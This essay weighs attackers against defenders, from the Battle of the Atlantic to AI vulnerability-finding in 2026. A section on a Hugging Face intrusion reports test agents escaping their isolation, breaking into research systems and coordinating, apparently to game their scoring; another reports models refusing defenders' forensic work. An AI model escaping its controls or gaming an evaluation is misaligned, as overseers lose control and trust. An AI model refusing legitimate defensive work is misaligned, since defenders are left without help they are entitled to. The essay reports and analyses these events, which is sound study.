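Attackers and defenders may both get much better tools at the same time. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, asked which side gains when both increase their efforts equally. In their model of software, a system has $N$ vulnerabilities. The attacker finds $A$ of them at random and the defender finds and fixes $D$. Each flaw that the attacker finds has a chance of $(N-D)/N$ of being one that the defender missed. As long as neither side has found everything, the expected number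 of flaws that the attacker can use is

$$A \times \frac{N-D}{N}.$$

With ten vulnerabilities and equal effort on both sides, the results are:

| Flaws each side finds | Flaws the attacker can use |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 0 |

At low levels of effort, the two sides mostly find different flaws, so extra effort on both sides helps the attacker. Once they have found more than half of the flaws, they increasingly find the same ones, and the attacker can't use a flaw the defender has also found. Garfinkel and Dafoe find a similar pattern in invasions, where a small army leaves gaps in its line and a large one can cover the whole border. They suggest that France might have done noticeably better in 1940 if both it and Germany had had twice the resources, because cost was one reason France had not extended the Maginot Line along the Belgian border.

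Missile defence probably doesn't follow this pattern. Suppose a ship fires two interceptors at each incoming missile, and each interceptor independently hits 80 per cent of the time. Each missile then has a 4 per cent chance of getting through, so the ship should expect 0.4 hits from ten missiles and four from 100, even though it fires ten times as many interceptors at the larger attack. The defender could reverse this only by filling the air with interceptors so densely that nothing could pass, but they would start to hit one another long before that. Drones can hover, coordinate and attack several targets in turn, so Garfinkel and Dafoe think a dense enough screen of them might be possible.

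The software result is encouraging for the long run, but it depends on defenders finding nearly every flaw. In a system with 1,000 flaws, equal effort starts to favour the defender once each side has found 500. At that point the attacker still has an expected 250 usable flaws, and that number falls below one only when the defender has found 999. A single flaw may be enough for a serious attack, so the defender could improve its position for years without becoming safe.

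The model also keeps the number of flaws fixed, but programmers add new ones all the time, so defenders have to find flaws faster than programmers create them. Garfinkel and Dafoe point out that the model is unfair to defenders in one respect, because if both sides use similar tools, they will tend to find the same flaws, which leaves fewer for the attacker.

Finally, the model leaves out delays in installing patches, like the one that exposed hospitals to WannaCry. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* cites a British government survey in which only 32 per cent of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks.

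## When the well-meaning side won, and why

By the summer of 1940, Germany had beaten France, and Britain was fighting on with very few allies. Five years later, Germany surrendered. The Allied recovery is the best evidence that well-meaning defenders with more resources win in the end, although they needed the help of the Soviet Union, whose intentions were far from good. The fight over Atlantic shipping is the most useful part to examine because both sides kept detailed records and spent years improving their tools in response to each other.

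### The Battle of the Atlantic

Britain depended on ships for much of its food and nearly all its oil, and any invasion of Europe would need American troops and equipment shipped across the Atlantic. German submarines (U-boats) tried to sink merchant ships faster than the Allies could build them. The Allies' main defence was the convoy, a group of merchant ships escorted by warships. Up to 25 U-boats spread out across a likely route, about 20 miles apart, to find convoys. The first to sight one radioed headquarters, which sent in the others.

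The figures below cover all oceans and come from *The Battle of the Atlantic*, a chapter of Britain's official naval history, and *Large Wolf Packs Battle North Atlantic Convoys*, part of an American study of the campaign.

| Month | Merchant ships sunk by U-boats | Tons | U-boats sunk | Ships per U-boat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 1942 | 116 | 712,000 | 17 | 6.8 |
| December 1942 | 62 | 344,000 | 13 | 4.8 |
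| January 1943 | 37 | 203,000 | 11 | 3.4 |
| February 1943 | 63 | 359,000 | 23 | 2.7 |
| March 1943 | 108 | 627,000 | 16 | 6.8 |
| April 1943 | 56 | 328,000 | 17 | 3.3 |
| May 1943 | 50 | 265,000 | 47 | 1.1 |
| June 1943 | 20 | 96,000 | 19 | 1.1 |

Storms explain much of the drop in January. In March, forty U-boats gathered against two convoys sailing close together and sank 21 ships, losing one of their own. Nearly two thirds of the ships lost that month were in convoy, and the British naval staff began to fear that convoys no longer worked.

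The battle turned in early May around a convoy called ONS 5. About 40 U-boats attacked it and sank 12 ships. In fog on the night of 5 May, the U-boats attacked about 24 more times without hitting anything, while the escorts, which could find them by radar, sank four. Two weeks later a convoy of 38 ships crossed without a loss, and its escorts and aircraft sank five U-boats. Admiral Karl Dönitz, who commanded the German navy, withdrew his U-boats from the North Atlantic convoy routes on 24 May. He sent them back in the autumn, but they never again came close to winning.

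### Codes, aircraft and radar

British code-breaking helped Atlantic convoys avoid German U-boats. Germany sent its U-boats their orders by radio, encrypted with the Enigma machine, and code-breakers at Bletchley Park could read many of these orders from mid-1941. In *Ultra and the Battle of the Atlantic* (Beesly, Rohwer and Knowles, 1977), a set of three papers, the German historian Jürgen Rohwer compares periods with and without this help. U-boats found 4 per cent of North Atlantic convoys in the summer of 1941, when the British could read the orders at once, and 18 per cent in the following months, when there were short delays. In the second half of 1942, when a new cipher stopped the British from reading the orders, U-boats found 34 per cent, although only a few more U-boats were on the route than a year before.

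German code-breakers were reading British convoy orders too, until the British changed their codes in June 1943. For days in February 1943, the British rerouted a convoy and the Germans moved a line of U-boats to intercept it, each side reading the other's latest instructions. Bletchley Park decrypted the last German order a few hours too late, and the convoy lost about 15 ships.

Rohwer ranks code-breaking first among the causes of the Allied victory in spring 1943, and thinks the turning point would have come months later without it. Patrick Beesly, who had worked in the British submarine tracking room, thought the Allies would still have won without it, but later and with heavier losses. But Cox (2018), in *Black May*, calls Allied intelligence in May 1943 the weakest of the war and declines to name any single decisive factor. The evidence that code-breaking mattered is much stronger for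 1941, when it kept convoys away from U-boats. In May 1943 the U-boats found several convoys and lost the fights that followed.

Aircraft mattered more in those fights. A U-boat of that period had to travel on the surface to keep up with a convoy, and an approaching aircraft forced it to dive. Between January and May 1943, U-boats sank only two ships from Atlantic convoys that had an anti-submarine aircraft with them at the time. But few Allied aircraft could reach the middle of the ocean. In February the Allies had 18 that could. By mid-April they had 41, and small aircraft carriers had begun to sail with some convoys.

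Radar is the clearest example of each side responding to the other. In autumn 1942, U-boats began carrying a receiver that detected the radar of approaching aircraft in time to dive. In the Bay of Biscay, which U-boats crossed to reach their French bases, sightings by patrolling aircraft fell from nine U-boats per 1,000 flying hours to four. In early 1943 the Allies introduced shorter-wavelength radar that the receiver could not detect, and sightings rose to 11. German engineers suspected an infrared sensor and spent a lot of effort on special paint to counter it. Dönitz lost faith in the receivers and told his crews to surface by day and fight the aircraft with guns, which gave the aircraft many more targets.

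### Output, geography, alliance and learning

The Allies were already building ships faster than Germany could sink them. From October 1942 to June 1943, they built an average of 1,026,000 tons a month and lost 491,000 tons to all causes. Even in March, they lost only about 693,000 tons to enemy action, so at the average rate of building, the merchant fleet would still have grown. In tonnage, the situation in March was therefore less desperate than the naval staff feared. But new ships could not replace lost cargoes or experienced crews, and with about 5 per cent of ships lost per crossing, a ship had only a 60 per cent chance of surviving ten crossings. The loss rate over the whole war was far lower, at one ship in every 131 that sailed, according to British Official Wireless' *Striking Facts of Battle of Atlantic*.

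Much of the Allies' sudden improvement against the U-boats came from training and from putting a few scarce aircraft and ships in the right place. Output does not explain it. The number of Allied ships suitable for ocean escort rose by 28 per cent over those nine months, from about 745 to 950, but the Allies sank almost three times as many U-boats in May as in March. In February a convoy with twelve escorts, twice the usual number, lost 13 ships because the reinforcements had never trained with the rest. That month HMS *Viscount*, a destroyer nearly 25 years old with an experienced crew, sank a U-boat.

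The Allies also used some of their resources badly. Between January and May 1943, British and American bombers flew about 7,000 sorties against U-boat bases and building yards and lost 266 aircraft. No bomb ever penetrated a U-boat shelter in the French ports. *Large Wolf Packs Battle North Atlantic Convoys* credits the raids with slowing repairs, but the official British historian saw no appreciable effect on the battle. He thought that if the Allies had lost in the Atlantic, the main cause would have been the lack of two more squadrons of long-range aircraft.

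The Allies had those aircraft. By July 1943 the US Navy had 209 Liberators, the bomber best able to close the gap, and was using many of them in the Pacific, while British Coastal Command had 37 with the necessary range. At a conference in March 1943, the Americans proposed leaving the North Atlantic convoys to Britain and Canada. They eventually agreed to protect tanker convoys further south, lend an aircraft carrier and help provide 255 Liberators for the North Atlantic, most of which arrived after the crisis. Britain and the United States never agreed on a single commander for the Atlantic. The Allies cooperated much better than the League had over Ethiopia, but with plenty of friction, even though they were already fighting the same war.

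Geography gave the Allies time to sort this out, because German tanks could not cross the Channel and German bombers could not reach American shipyards. By May 1943 the Allies had been fighting U-boats for 45 months, whereas France was defeated in six weeks in 1940.

*The economics of World War II* (Harrison, 1998) describes the same pattern for the war as a whole. The Allies had twice the GDP of the Axis powers in 1941 and 3.3 times as much in 1944, and from 1942 to 1944 they made about five times as many tanks. But until about the end of 1941, German and Japanese skill and surprise mattered more than these resources. Harrison thinks the early Axis campaigns stopped short of victory mainly because of military mistakes, not economic weakness, so the Allies owed some of the time they needed to their enemies' errors.

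### The Soviet Union's part

Superior resources explain the Soviet victories much less well. Before the war, the Soviet Union had about the same GDP as Germany but only 40 per cent of its income per person, and by 1942 the German invasion had given Germany a substantial economic advantage. Poor countries under such an attack usually collapse, as Russia had in the First World War. Harrison treats the Soviet Union as an exception because it mobilised for war as thoroughly as a much richer country. It also had a lot of territory to retreat across.

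Most German soldiers killed in the war died fighting the Soviet Union, which lost about 27 million of its own people. O'Brien, in *How the War was Won*, argues that historians pay too much attention to these land battles, because Allied air and sea power destroyed over half of the Axis's equipment before it reached a battlefield. Harrison (2015), in *World War II*, a review of the book, sees much merit in this view. But equipment losses don't measure how many soldiers were lost, and without the Soviet army, the British and Americans would have faced a far larger German army in France.

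The Soviet government did not act in good faith before it became an ally. It supplied Germany with oil and grain until the German invasion in June 1941, had its police shoot about 22,000 Polish prisoners in the spring of 1940, and annexed Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania the same year. After the war it imposed communist governments on most of eastern Europe. Britain and France had gone to war over Poland's independence, but Poland did not really regain it until 1989. The western Allies also did things that are hard to call well-meaning. In January 1943 the British Cabinet approved bombing the French towns around the U-boat bases, after deciding that the crisis at sea justified the civilian deaths.

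The war is therefore good evidence that a larger coalition can recover from early defeats. It is weaker evidence that well-meaning actors tend to win, because the coalition might have lost without a member that had recently helped the aggressor.

### Why encryption favours the defender

Modern encryption protects people without any such coalition. It scrambles a message using a key, a secret number that the recipient needs to read it. An attacker with no better method has to try every possible key. A key of $n$ binary digits, or bits, has $2^n$ possible values, so each extra bit doubles the attacker's work and adds almost nothing to the user's.

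In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a 56-bit key in 56 hours. The usual minimum today is 128 bits. With equal luck, the same machine would find a 128-bit key in

$$56 \text{ hours} \times 2^{128-56} \approx 3 \times 10^{19} \text{ years}.$$

A machine a trillion times faster would still need about 30 million years. Moving from 128-bit to 256-bit keys in the most widely used cipher makes a computer do about 40 per cent more rounds of scrambling, but multiplies the number of possible keys by about $3 \times 10^{38}$. No other case so far comes near this ratio between the defender's work and the attacker's.

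These figures hold only if the attacker has no shortcut, and nobody has proved that for the ciphers in everyday use. The Enigma's designers also relied on there being no shortcut. Rohwer puts the number of settings on the standard naval machine at about 160 trillion, and other counts are much higher. Bletchley Park's code-breakers avoided trying them all by guessing phrases that a message probably contained, using captured documents and exploiting German operators' mistakes.

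Attackers today usually bypass the encryption. They infect a phone and read messages after it has decrypted them, trick someone into handing over a password, or exploit a flaw in the software. Governments can also order a company to give up the keys it holds. If a user protects a 256-bit key with a password of eight lower-case letters, an attacker has only $26^8$, or about 209 billion, passwords to try. At the speed of the 1998 machine, this would take less than three seconds, although good software deliberately slows down each guess.

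Large quantum computers could break the methods that most websites now use to agree on encryption keys. The United States published standards for replacements in August 2024, but an attacker can record messages now and decrypt them later. Encryption also protects anyone with a secret, whatever their intentions. Germany's new cipher protected its U-boats' messages for most of 1942, and criminals now use the same encryption as banks.

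### Spam

Email users have never beaten spam, but they have reduced it to a nuisance. The security firm Kaspersky classified about 47 per cent of the world's email as spam in 2024, down from about 80 per cent in 2011. Google claims its Gmail filters block more than 99.9 per cent of spam, malicious software and messages that try to steal passwords. Google is reporting on its own product, but the figure fits most people's experience of their inboxes.

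Spam remains profitable because sending it costs almost nothing. In 2008 the computer scientist Chris Kanich and his colleagues took over part of a spam network and counted its sales. Nearly 350 million messages advertising a pharmacy produced 28 purchases, or about one for every 12 million. If a filter stops 999 of every 1,000 messages, a spammer has to send 1,000 times as many to reach the same number of people.

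Defenders have several advantages over spammers. A large email provider sees the same message arrive in thousands of accounts, and when one user reports it, the filter can protect all the others. Providers also share lists of suspicious senders. In November 2008, internet companies cut off McColo, an American firm that hosted many of the computers controlling spam networks. The world's spam fell by more than half almost overnight, but it recovered within months.

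Spam filtering counts as a success mainly because an unwanted advertisement that gets through does little harm. Filtering works less well against a message that a criminal writes for one victim, because the provider may have no other copies to recognise it by. The FBI recorded about $2.8 billion of losses in 2024 from frauds in which criminals, often posing as a manager or a supplier, persuaded businesses to send them money.

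### The limited spread of nuclear weapons

In March 1963, when four countries had nuclear weapons, President Kennedy warned that ten might have them by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975. By 1975 only China and, most experts believe, Israel had joined the four, and India had tested a device. Nine countries have nuclear weapons today. South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them, and Sweden, South Korea and Taiwan worked towards a bomb but gave up.

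Kennedy's warning described what might happen if governments did nothing, but the gap between 20 and nine does not measure how well their efforts worked, because some countries on the lists of that time might never have wanted a bomb. Still, scholars have identified several causes of restraint, including American protection and the threat to remove it. The United States pressed South Korea to stop in the 1970s and made Taiwan close its programme in 1988, after a Taiwanese scientist defected. The political scientist Nicholas Miller argues that the threat of American sanctions has also deterred other countries from starting programmes, a success that is easy to miss because it leaves no programme to observe.

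Etel Solingen gives more weight to domestic politics and finds that leaders who depend on foreign trade and investment tend to avoid nuclear weapons. Jacques Hymans argues that many rulers who wanted a bomb failed because they interfered with their scientists' work. Many scholars also credit the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most countries promised not to acquire nuclear weapons and agreed to inspections. These causes overlap so much that nobody can say how many bombs each one prevented. South Korea, for example, needed American protection, depended on trade and joined the treaty in 1975.

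Joint action to stop the spread of nuclear weapons worked unusually well, partly because the Soviet Union and the United States both wanted to keep the bomb from other countries. This was hardly selfless, since it preserved their own advantage. Making the material for a bomb also takes years, which gave them time to put pressure on governments. But limiting the number of nuclear states has not removed the danger, because any one of the nine could kill millions of people.

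### The Anglo-German naval race

Britain outbuilt Germany at sea before 1914 but still had to fight it. Germany began building a large battle fleet in 1898. Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who planned the fleet, hoped to make it strong enough that Britain would not risk a war. In 1906 Britain launched HMS *Dreadnought*, which made all earlier battleships obsolete, including Britain's own. This gave Germany a chance to catch up, and the race became much more intense. In 1909, after public alarm about German building, the British government agreed to order eight large ships instead of four.

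By 1912 Germany was giving priority to its army. When war broke out in August 1914, Britain had 29 modern battleships and battlecruisers to Germany's 17, by a common count. Britain had won the race in the sense that it kept a comfortable lead. But the war grew out of a crisis in the Balkans, and Britain entered it when Germany invaded Belgium. Historians disagree about how much the naval race contributed to the war, but it helped push Britain towards France and Russia and left many people on both sides expecting a war.

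Britain's lead still allowed its navy to blockade Germany for four years, but it gave much less protection against submarines. In April 1917, U-boats sank about 860,000 tons of shipping, more than in any month of the Second World War, and Britain recovered only after it began to use convoys. A country can thus win an arms race in one weapon but still fail to prevent war and come close to being defeated by a different weapon.

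### Five conditions

Five conditions help distinguish these cases from the defeats of France and Ethiopia: whether the defender could survive its first loss, had time to learn, had greater resources, acted with others, and faced a problem whose structure favoured defence.

| Case | Survivable first loss | Time to learn | Superior resources | Joint action | Structure favours defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
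| Atlantic, 1939–45 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mostly | No |
| Encryption | Usually | Yes | Not needed | Hardly needed | Yes |
| Spam | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Nuclear spread | So far | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Partly |
| Naval race | No | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| France, 1940 | No | No | Roughly equal | Partly | No |
| Ethiopia, 1935–36 | No | No | No | No | No |

The entries are judgements. Britain gets a "no" for its first loss in the naval race because Winston Churchill said the commander of the British fleet could lose the war in an afternoon. For nuclear spread, the first loss means another country getting the bomb, which the world has survived several times. The answer might be different if it meant a bomb being used on a city.

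Seven cases are too few to show which of the five conditions matters most, and they were not a random sample. But a defender seems to need to survive the first loss and have time to learn before superior resources can help. France, for example, signed an armistice eighteen months before the United States entered the Second World War in December 1941.

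## Attackers and defenders with AI in computer security, 2025–2026

Historical cases are evidence for or against the claim about AI only by analogy. Computer security has provided more direct evidence since April 2026, because a few companies have had a much better AI tool for finding software flaws than their attackers have. Researchers can also count the results, since companies publish the flaws they fix, and governments and security firms list the ones that attackers have used.

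### Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which gave a group of large American organisations, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, early access to Claude Mythos Preview. This model can find a flaw in a program and write a working attack on it with little human help. The partners could use it only for defensive work on their own software and on open-source software. IBM joined in May, and about 150 more organisations in June. Anthropic did not give access to independent security researchers or to companies controlled from China or Russia, which it already barred from all its models.

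*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) collects independent tests of Mythos. The UK government's AI Security Institute found that Mythos solved 73 per cent of a set of expert-level hacking exercises that no model could solve a year earlier. It also completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in three of ten attempts, although nobody was defending the network. In a US government test, Mythos achieved 57 per cent of the attack goals, compared with 41 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 21 per cent for the Chinese model GLM-5.2.

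The defenders in Glasswing therefore had money, skilled staff and a clear lead, so the project is a fair test of OpenAI's claim that defenders have a temporary advantage. It is a poor test of LeCun's claim because the open release he favoured would have given Mythos to attackers and defenders on the same day.

### More flaws found

Mosk's data cover all 177,104 flaws that companies and researchers made public between January 2024 and October 2026. He compared 13 Glasswing firms with 267 Chinese firms, which could not join, over the six months before and the six months after the launch. His method takes the growth in the Glasswing firms' disclosures and subtracts the growth in the Chinese firms' disclosures. The difference is 0.784 on a logarithmic scale, which is an increase of

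$$e^{0.784} - 1 \approx 1.19,$$

or about 120 per cent. He repeated the calculation with other groups and dates:

| Comparison | Period | Rise in disclosures |
|---|---|---|
| 267 Chinese firms | October 2025 – September 2026 | about 120% |
| 27 well-known Chinese firms | October 2025 – September 2026 | about 90% |
| 26 large non-Chinese firms | October 2025 – May 2026 | about 40% |
| 267 Chinese firms, with a pretend launch in April 2025 | October 2024 – September 2025 | none |

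Disclosures of high-impact flaws also rose, to about two and a half times their earlier level. Before the launch, the average Glasswing firm's own staff found about 4 of its published flaws per month, and afterwards they found 32. The median time between registering a flaw and publishing it fell from 75 days to 22, so the firms were not just publishing old reports.

A comparison with Chinese firms could mislead if China began holding back more flaws in April. Chinese law already requires companies to report flaws to a ministry within two days and restricts what they can share abroad. But Chinese firms published more of their own flaws after the launch, about 62 a month, up from 46. Public data cannot rule out that the authorities kept some flaws completely secret.

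The 40 per cent figure deserves more attention than the headline result, because the other large non-Chinese firms are more like the Glasswing firms. Mosk ended that comparison in May because some of these firms may have gained access to Mythos in June. The shorter period explains part of the difference between the two results, since the rise relative to Chinese firms was also smaller in the first two months. But companies outside the original group also published many more flaws in the summer. Oracle published 28 a month before the launch and about 720 a month between June and September. Anthropic has not named the organisations that joined in June.

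Worldwide, disclosures rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August, according to Google figures in The Indian Express' *OpenAI says its AI pipeline found, patched 948 Linux security flaws* (2026). The Glasswing firms account for only about a quarter of that increase. Other AI tools probably explain some of the rest, and the large American firms also used them. Mosk checked one of these tools, Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, and still found an effect of Mythos. Access to Mythos almost certainly led firms to find more flaws, but the 120 per cent figure is less certain.

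The project also seems to have changed where independent researchers, many of whom earn rewards for reporting flaws to software companies, looked for them. After the launch, researchers who had worked only on Glasswing firms' code reported 57 per cent fewer flaws there and about two and a half times as many in other non-Chinese companies' code. Some of the drop may continue a trend from 2025. If the shift is real, companies without Mythos also benefited a little from it.

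### The same number of attacks

Publishing a flaw can help attackers, because they learn where to look before everyone has installed the patch. Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4 per cent of the Glasswing firms' flaws within a month of publication. After it, that share fell by about 0.9 percentage points, or about two thirds, relative to the share for the Chinese firms.

The number of exploited flaws did not change, so the lower share is not a clear victory for the defenders. Both before and after the launch, the Glasswing firms together published about 6.5 flaws a month that attackers exploited within three months. If a company publishes 100 flaws and attackers use two, the share is 2 per cent. If it then publishes 250 and attackers still use two, the share falls to 0.8 per cent, but its customers have suffered just as many attacks.

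Mosk himself gives this explanation and calls the fall in the share "suggestive rather than established". The numbers are small. In his main window, attackers exploited 59 of the Glasswing firms' flaws within three months and only eight of the Chinese firms'. His data rule out a doubling of attacks on the Glasswing firms, but not a moderate rise or fall.

The unchanged number is partly good news, because publishing so many extra flaws could have led to a wave of attacks, and none came in those months. Finding the flaws made people safer only if attackers would otherwise have found them later. If so, the number of "zero-days", flaws that attackers are already using when the public learns about them, should fall. It has not fallen so far, but it may be too early to expect this, because attackers probably developed most of the zero-days they used in summer 2026 before Mythos existed.

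Mosk also counted flaws with public exploit code, which shows how to use a flaw and is often posted by researchers. The number of Glasswing flaws with such code rose by about two thirds relative to the other large non-Chinese firms, roughly in line with disclosures. Attackers therefore had more ready-made tools but apparently did not use more of them. Mosk suggests that attackers have limited capacity and choose the most profitable flaws.

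His study is a preprint by one author and covers six months in which attackers did not have Mythos. It measures whether companies released patches, but not whether their customers installed them.

### From a discovered flaw to a working patch

Companies did not become slower at fixing flaws reported by outsiders. The teams that pass fixes on to Linux users also kept up, with a median delay of one day. But these figures cover only disclosed flaws. In May, Anthropic reported that its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws within a month and had not yet disclosed most of them. Between June and September, the Glasswing firms published about 1,900 flaws a month, of all severities. The two numbers are not exactly comparable, because the 10,000 may include flaws in other organisations' software, but the backlog is clearly large.

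Open-source projects have the same problem, often with fewer people to deal with it. *Patch the Planet*, a programme that OpenAI runs with the security firm Trail of Bits, looks for flaws in such projects and writes fixes for them. Exame's *OpenAI acelera busca por falhas, mas correções viram gargalo da defesa* (2026) reports its progress on 25 October:

| Stage | Number | Share of findings |
|---|---|---|
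| Possible flaws found | 1,995 | 100% |
| Patches written | 679 | 34% |
| Patches accepted by the projects | 466 | 23% |

Some findings are minor flaws, and others may not be flaws at all. Trail of Bits examined more than 130 changes that projects had accepted and found 21 cases where a change broke something, though none broke a security protection. Maintainers therefore have good reason to check each patch before accepting it, which takes time.

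Daniel Stenberg leads the development of curl, a program that a huge number of devices use to transfer data. He found Mythos's results on curl modest. Earlier in 2026, he had stopped paying rewards for reported flaws because people were sending him too many worthless AI-written reports. Experts have examined curl's code unusually thoroughly, so Mythos may find much more in neglected software. His experience also fits the Garfinkel and Dafoe model, in which defenders gain once they have found most of a program's flaws.

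OpenAI had more dramatic results with Linux, an operating system that runs much of the internet. In a mid-October run, an unreleased model confirmed 1,724 flaws within 30 hours. It wrote working attacks for 948 of them, each of which let someone with an ordinary account take full control of a computer. The Indian Express reports that the run cost $1.2 million, or about $1,280 per attack, and that OpenAI also produced patches.

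These figures show why it is hard to say whether attackers or defenders gain when finding flaws becomes cheap. A defender who wants to fix all 948 flaws pays $1.2 million. An attacker with the same model needs only one flaw and might spend $1,300 to find it, less than 1/900 as much. But one defender can pay that bill for everyone who uses Linux, and attackers then keep their advantage only against people who do not install the patches.

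### Organisations that adopt defences late

*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* divides organisations into two groups. "Leading-edge" organisations, such as Google, have large security teams and can adopt new tools quickly. "Trailing-edge" organisations depend on old software, have few security staff and install patches slowly. Most companies are closer to the second group. In a British government survey, only 40 per cent of businesses used two-factor authentication, which requires something besides a password to log in, and only 19 per cent had given their staff any security training in the past year.

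These companies are not necessarily foolish. Someone who attacks for money will usually bother only if

$$p \times g > c,$$

where $p$ is the chance of success, $g$ is the gain and $c$ is the cost of the attack. Suppose a criminal has a 20 per cent chance of getting $20,000 from a small company. The attack is worth $4,000 on average. If it takes $10,000 of a skilled person's time, nobody will carry it out, and the company can neglect its security without suffering for it. If AI reduces the cost to $1,000, the company becomes a profitable target, although its own defences are no worse than before.

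Most companies increase their security spending only after an attack. Much of the harm from a breach also falls on customers whose data is stolen, rather than on the company. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* predicts that these companies will invest more only after substantial damage. Even matching today's best defenders would not be enough, because AI will help attackers exploit newly published flaws sooner.

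Mosk's findings do not contradict this, because he studied the companies that make the software, while the organisations that run old versions of it face most of the danger. If those organisations are slow to install patches, every extra disclosure gives attackers another way in, as a published flaw in Windows did in 2017.

In a joint warning on 22 June, the cyber agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand told organisations to use AI in their defences but to get the basics right first. In *Spy agencies say AI can help combat AI cyber risks*, Murray compares buying AI without getting the basics right to getting "a robot guard dog to defend an unlocked door".

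### How long the lead lasts

Attackers were using AI well before Mythos. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including health-care providers and emergency services, and demand money to keep it private. In November it reported that a group it believed was backed by the Chinese state had used Claude against about thirty organisations, with the AI doing 80 to 90 per cent of the work. Only a few of those attacks succeeded, partly because Claude's output sometimes included made-up findings.

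Anthropic could detect these attackers and close their accounts because they were using its service, but it could not have done so if they had run an open-weight model on their own computers. How long open-weight models take to catch up is therefore very important in this debate. Mosk cites the AI Security Institute's finding that two leading Chinese models performed about as well on cyber tasks as American models released four to seven months earlier.

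If the same delay applied to Mythos, an open-weight model of similar ability would appear between early August and early November 2026. Mythos was an unusually large improvement, so catching up may take longer. GLM-5.2, which came out in June, achieved less than half as many of the attack goals as Mythos in the American government test. But two thirds of the findings in *Patch the Planet* still had no patch in late October, so many projects would be unprepared even if the open-weight model didn't appear until early November.

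The five countries estimated in their joint warning that models capable of serious attacks were months away from wide availability. The Cipher Brief's *When Hackers Get AI Co-Pilots* reports that some outside experts did not think the models were a wholly new kind of threat. Attackers may not need the best models. OpenAI's head of national security policy, Sasha Baker, told reporters in April that "even capable mid-tier systems" can give them a real advantage, according to Help Net Security's *Time to keep up with AI-driven attacks is narrowing, OpenAI says* (2026).

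OpenAI's *The Defense Factory* gives two reasons for thinking defenders are ahead. They can let AI examine their own code directly, and they can use newer models than attackers who rely on open-weight ones. The first advantage should last for software whose code is secret, but it does not apply to open-source software, which attackers can read too. The second lasts only as long as open-weight models trail the newest ones. OpenAI illustrates the defenders' lead with a graph, but notes that the curves are neither measurements nor forecasts.

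### The Hugging Face intrusion

The best-documented AI attack of 2026 came from OpenAI, which was trying to make its models safer. In July it was testing how well they could attack computers, with their safeguards reduced. The models were working as agents, carrying out long tasks without a person directing each step. They got past the controls that should have isolated them, then broke into parts of OpenAI's own research systems and those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for download.

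METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated the incident and published its findings in August. About 1,200 agents that should have been working separately had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents seemed to be mainly trying to find out how the test would score them.

The attack took place between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face's AI helped detect it, and the company made it public on 16 July. OpenAI, a well-meaning company with some of the best AI in the world, did not establish until 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that its own agents were probably responsible.

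AI helped the defenders here, which supports part of the claim. But the attacking AI belonged to a company that wants to equip defenders, and Anthropic has also disclosed intrusions by its own models during tests.

Brockman admits that the incident showed OpenAI had underestimated what its models could do in the real world. This also weakens confidence in estimates of the defenders' lead, because a developer that can misjudge its own models this badly will probably find it even harder to judge when attackers will have equally capable ones.

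### Safeguards that block defenders

After the attack, Hugging Face's staff first tried using models hosted by other companies to work out what the intruders had done. These models refused to help with the forensic work, presumably because studying an attack involves much of the same material as preparing one. The staff had to use an open-weight model instead.

Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many other defenders have also met high refusal rates in the leading models. The problem is hard to avoid when attackers and defenders ask for the same things. Suppose 990 defenders and 10 attackers ask a model for help, and its safeguards stop 90 per cent of the attackers and 20 per cent of the defenders. The safeguards will stop 9 attackers and 198 defenders.

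Whether this is worthwhile depends on which models attackers and defenders use instead. An attacker who switches to an open-weight model loses a few months of AI progress. A defender can also switch, as Hugging Face did, but then has a model no better than the attacker's. An attacker with a stolen or unreleased model would be ahead.

The Hugging Face case gives advocates of open-weight models a good argument, because the defenders could finish their work thanks to a model that no other company could restrict. But criminals can use the same model and remove any safeguards, so the case is a stronger argument for giving capable tools to defenders than for giving them to everyone.

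AI companies have responded by checking who their customers are. In August OpenAI offered a less restricted version of GPT-5.6 to defenders it had vetted, and in November it began offering a stronger model, GPT-6 Cyber, to a smaller group. Some researchers still complain that the limits on ordinary defenders disadvantage them against attackers who use unrestricted open-weight models, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026), which relays a TechCrunch report.

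Vetting also makes defenders dependent on the company that does it and on that company's government. Murray reports that in June the US government caused Anthropic to block access to Mythos because it feared that foreign adversaries might use the model against American government systems. A hospital that relied on such a model for its defences could lose them for reasons unrelated to the hospital.

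Even with full access, defenders have to be more careful than attackers. In *One does not simply defend agentically*, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warns that defenders cannot use AI in the same way attackers do. For example, an attacker may not care if an AI agent crashes a hospital's computers, but the hospital cannot let its own agent take that risk. This is another version of Dr. Good's problem, and better tools only partly solve it, because somebody still has to check what the tools do.

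### Proposals for using the lead

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February before Mythos, judged that it was still uncertain whether attackers or defenders would benefit more from AI. Evidence since then has not settled the question, but it has made it clearer when defenders might benefit. Large software companies with better models than their attackers can find many more flaws without an obvious rise in attacks. Nobody has yet shown that this protects the organisations that use their software.

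OpenAI's October proposals are partly an attempt to spread the benefit. OpenAI wants governments to require developers of the most advanced models, companies that host them or build products on them, and users to secure the systems they control. It also wants public money for old problems that AI did not create, such as insecure software, weak access controls and neglected maintenance. In its August open letter, OpenAI had asked governments to give hospitals, water utilities and local authorities AI tools and practical help in using them. It also recommended adding other protections around systems that an organisation cannot patch without interrupting an essential service.

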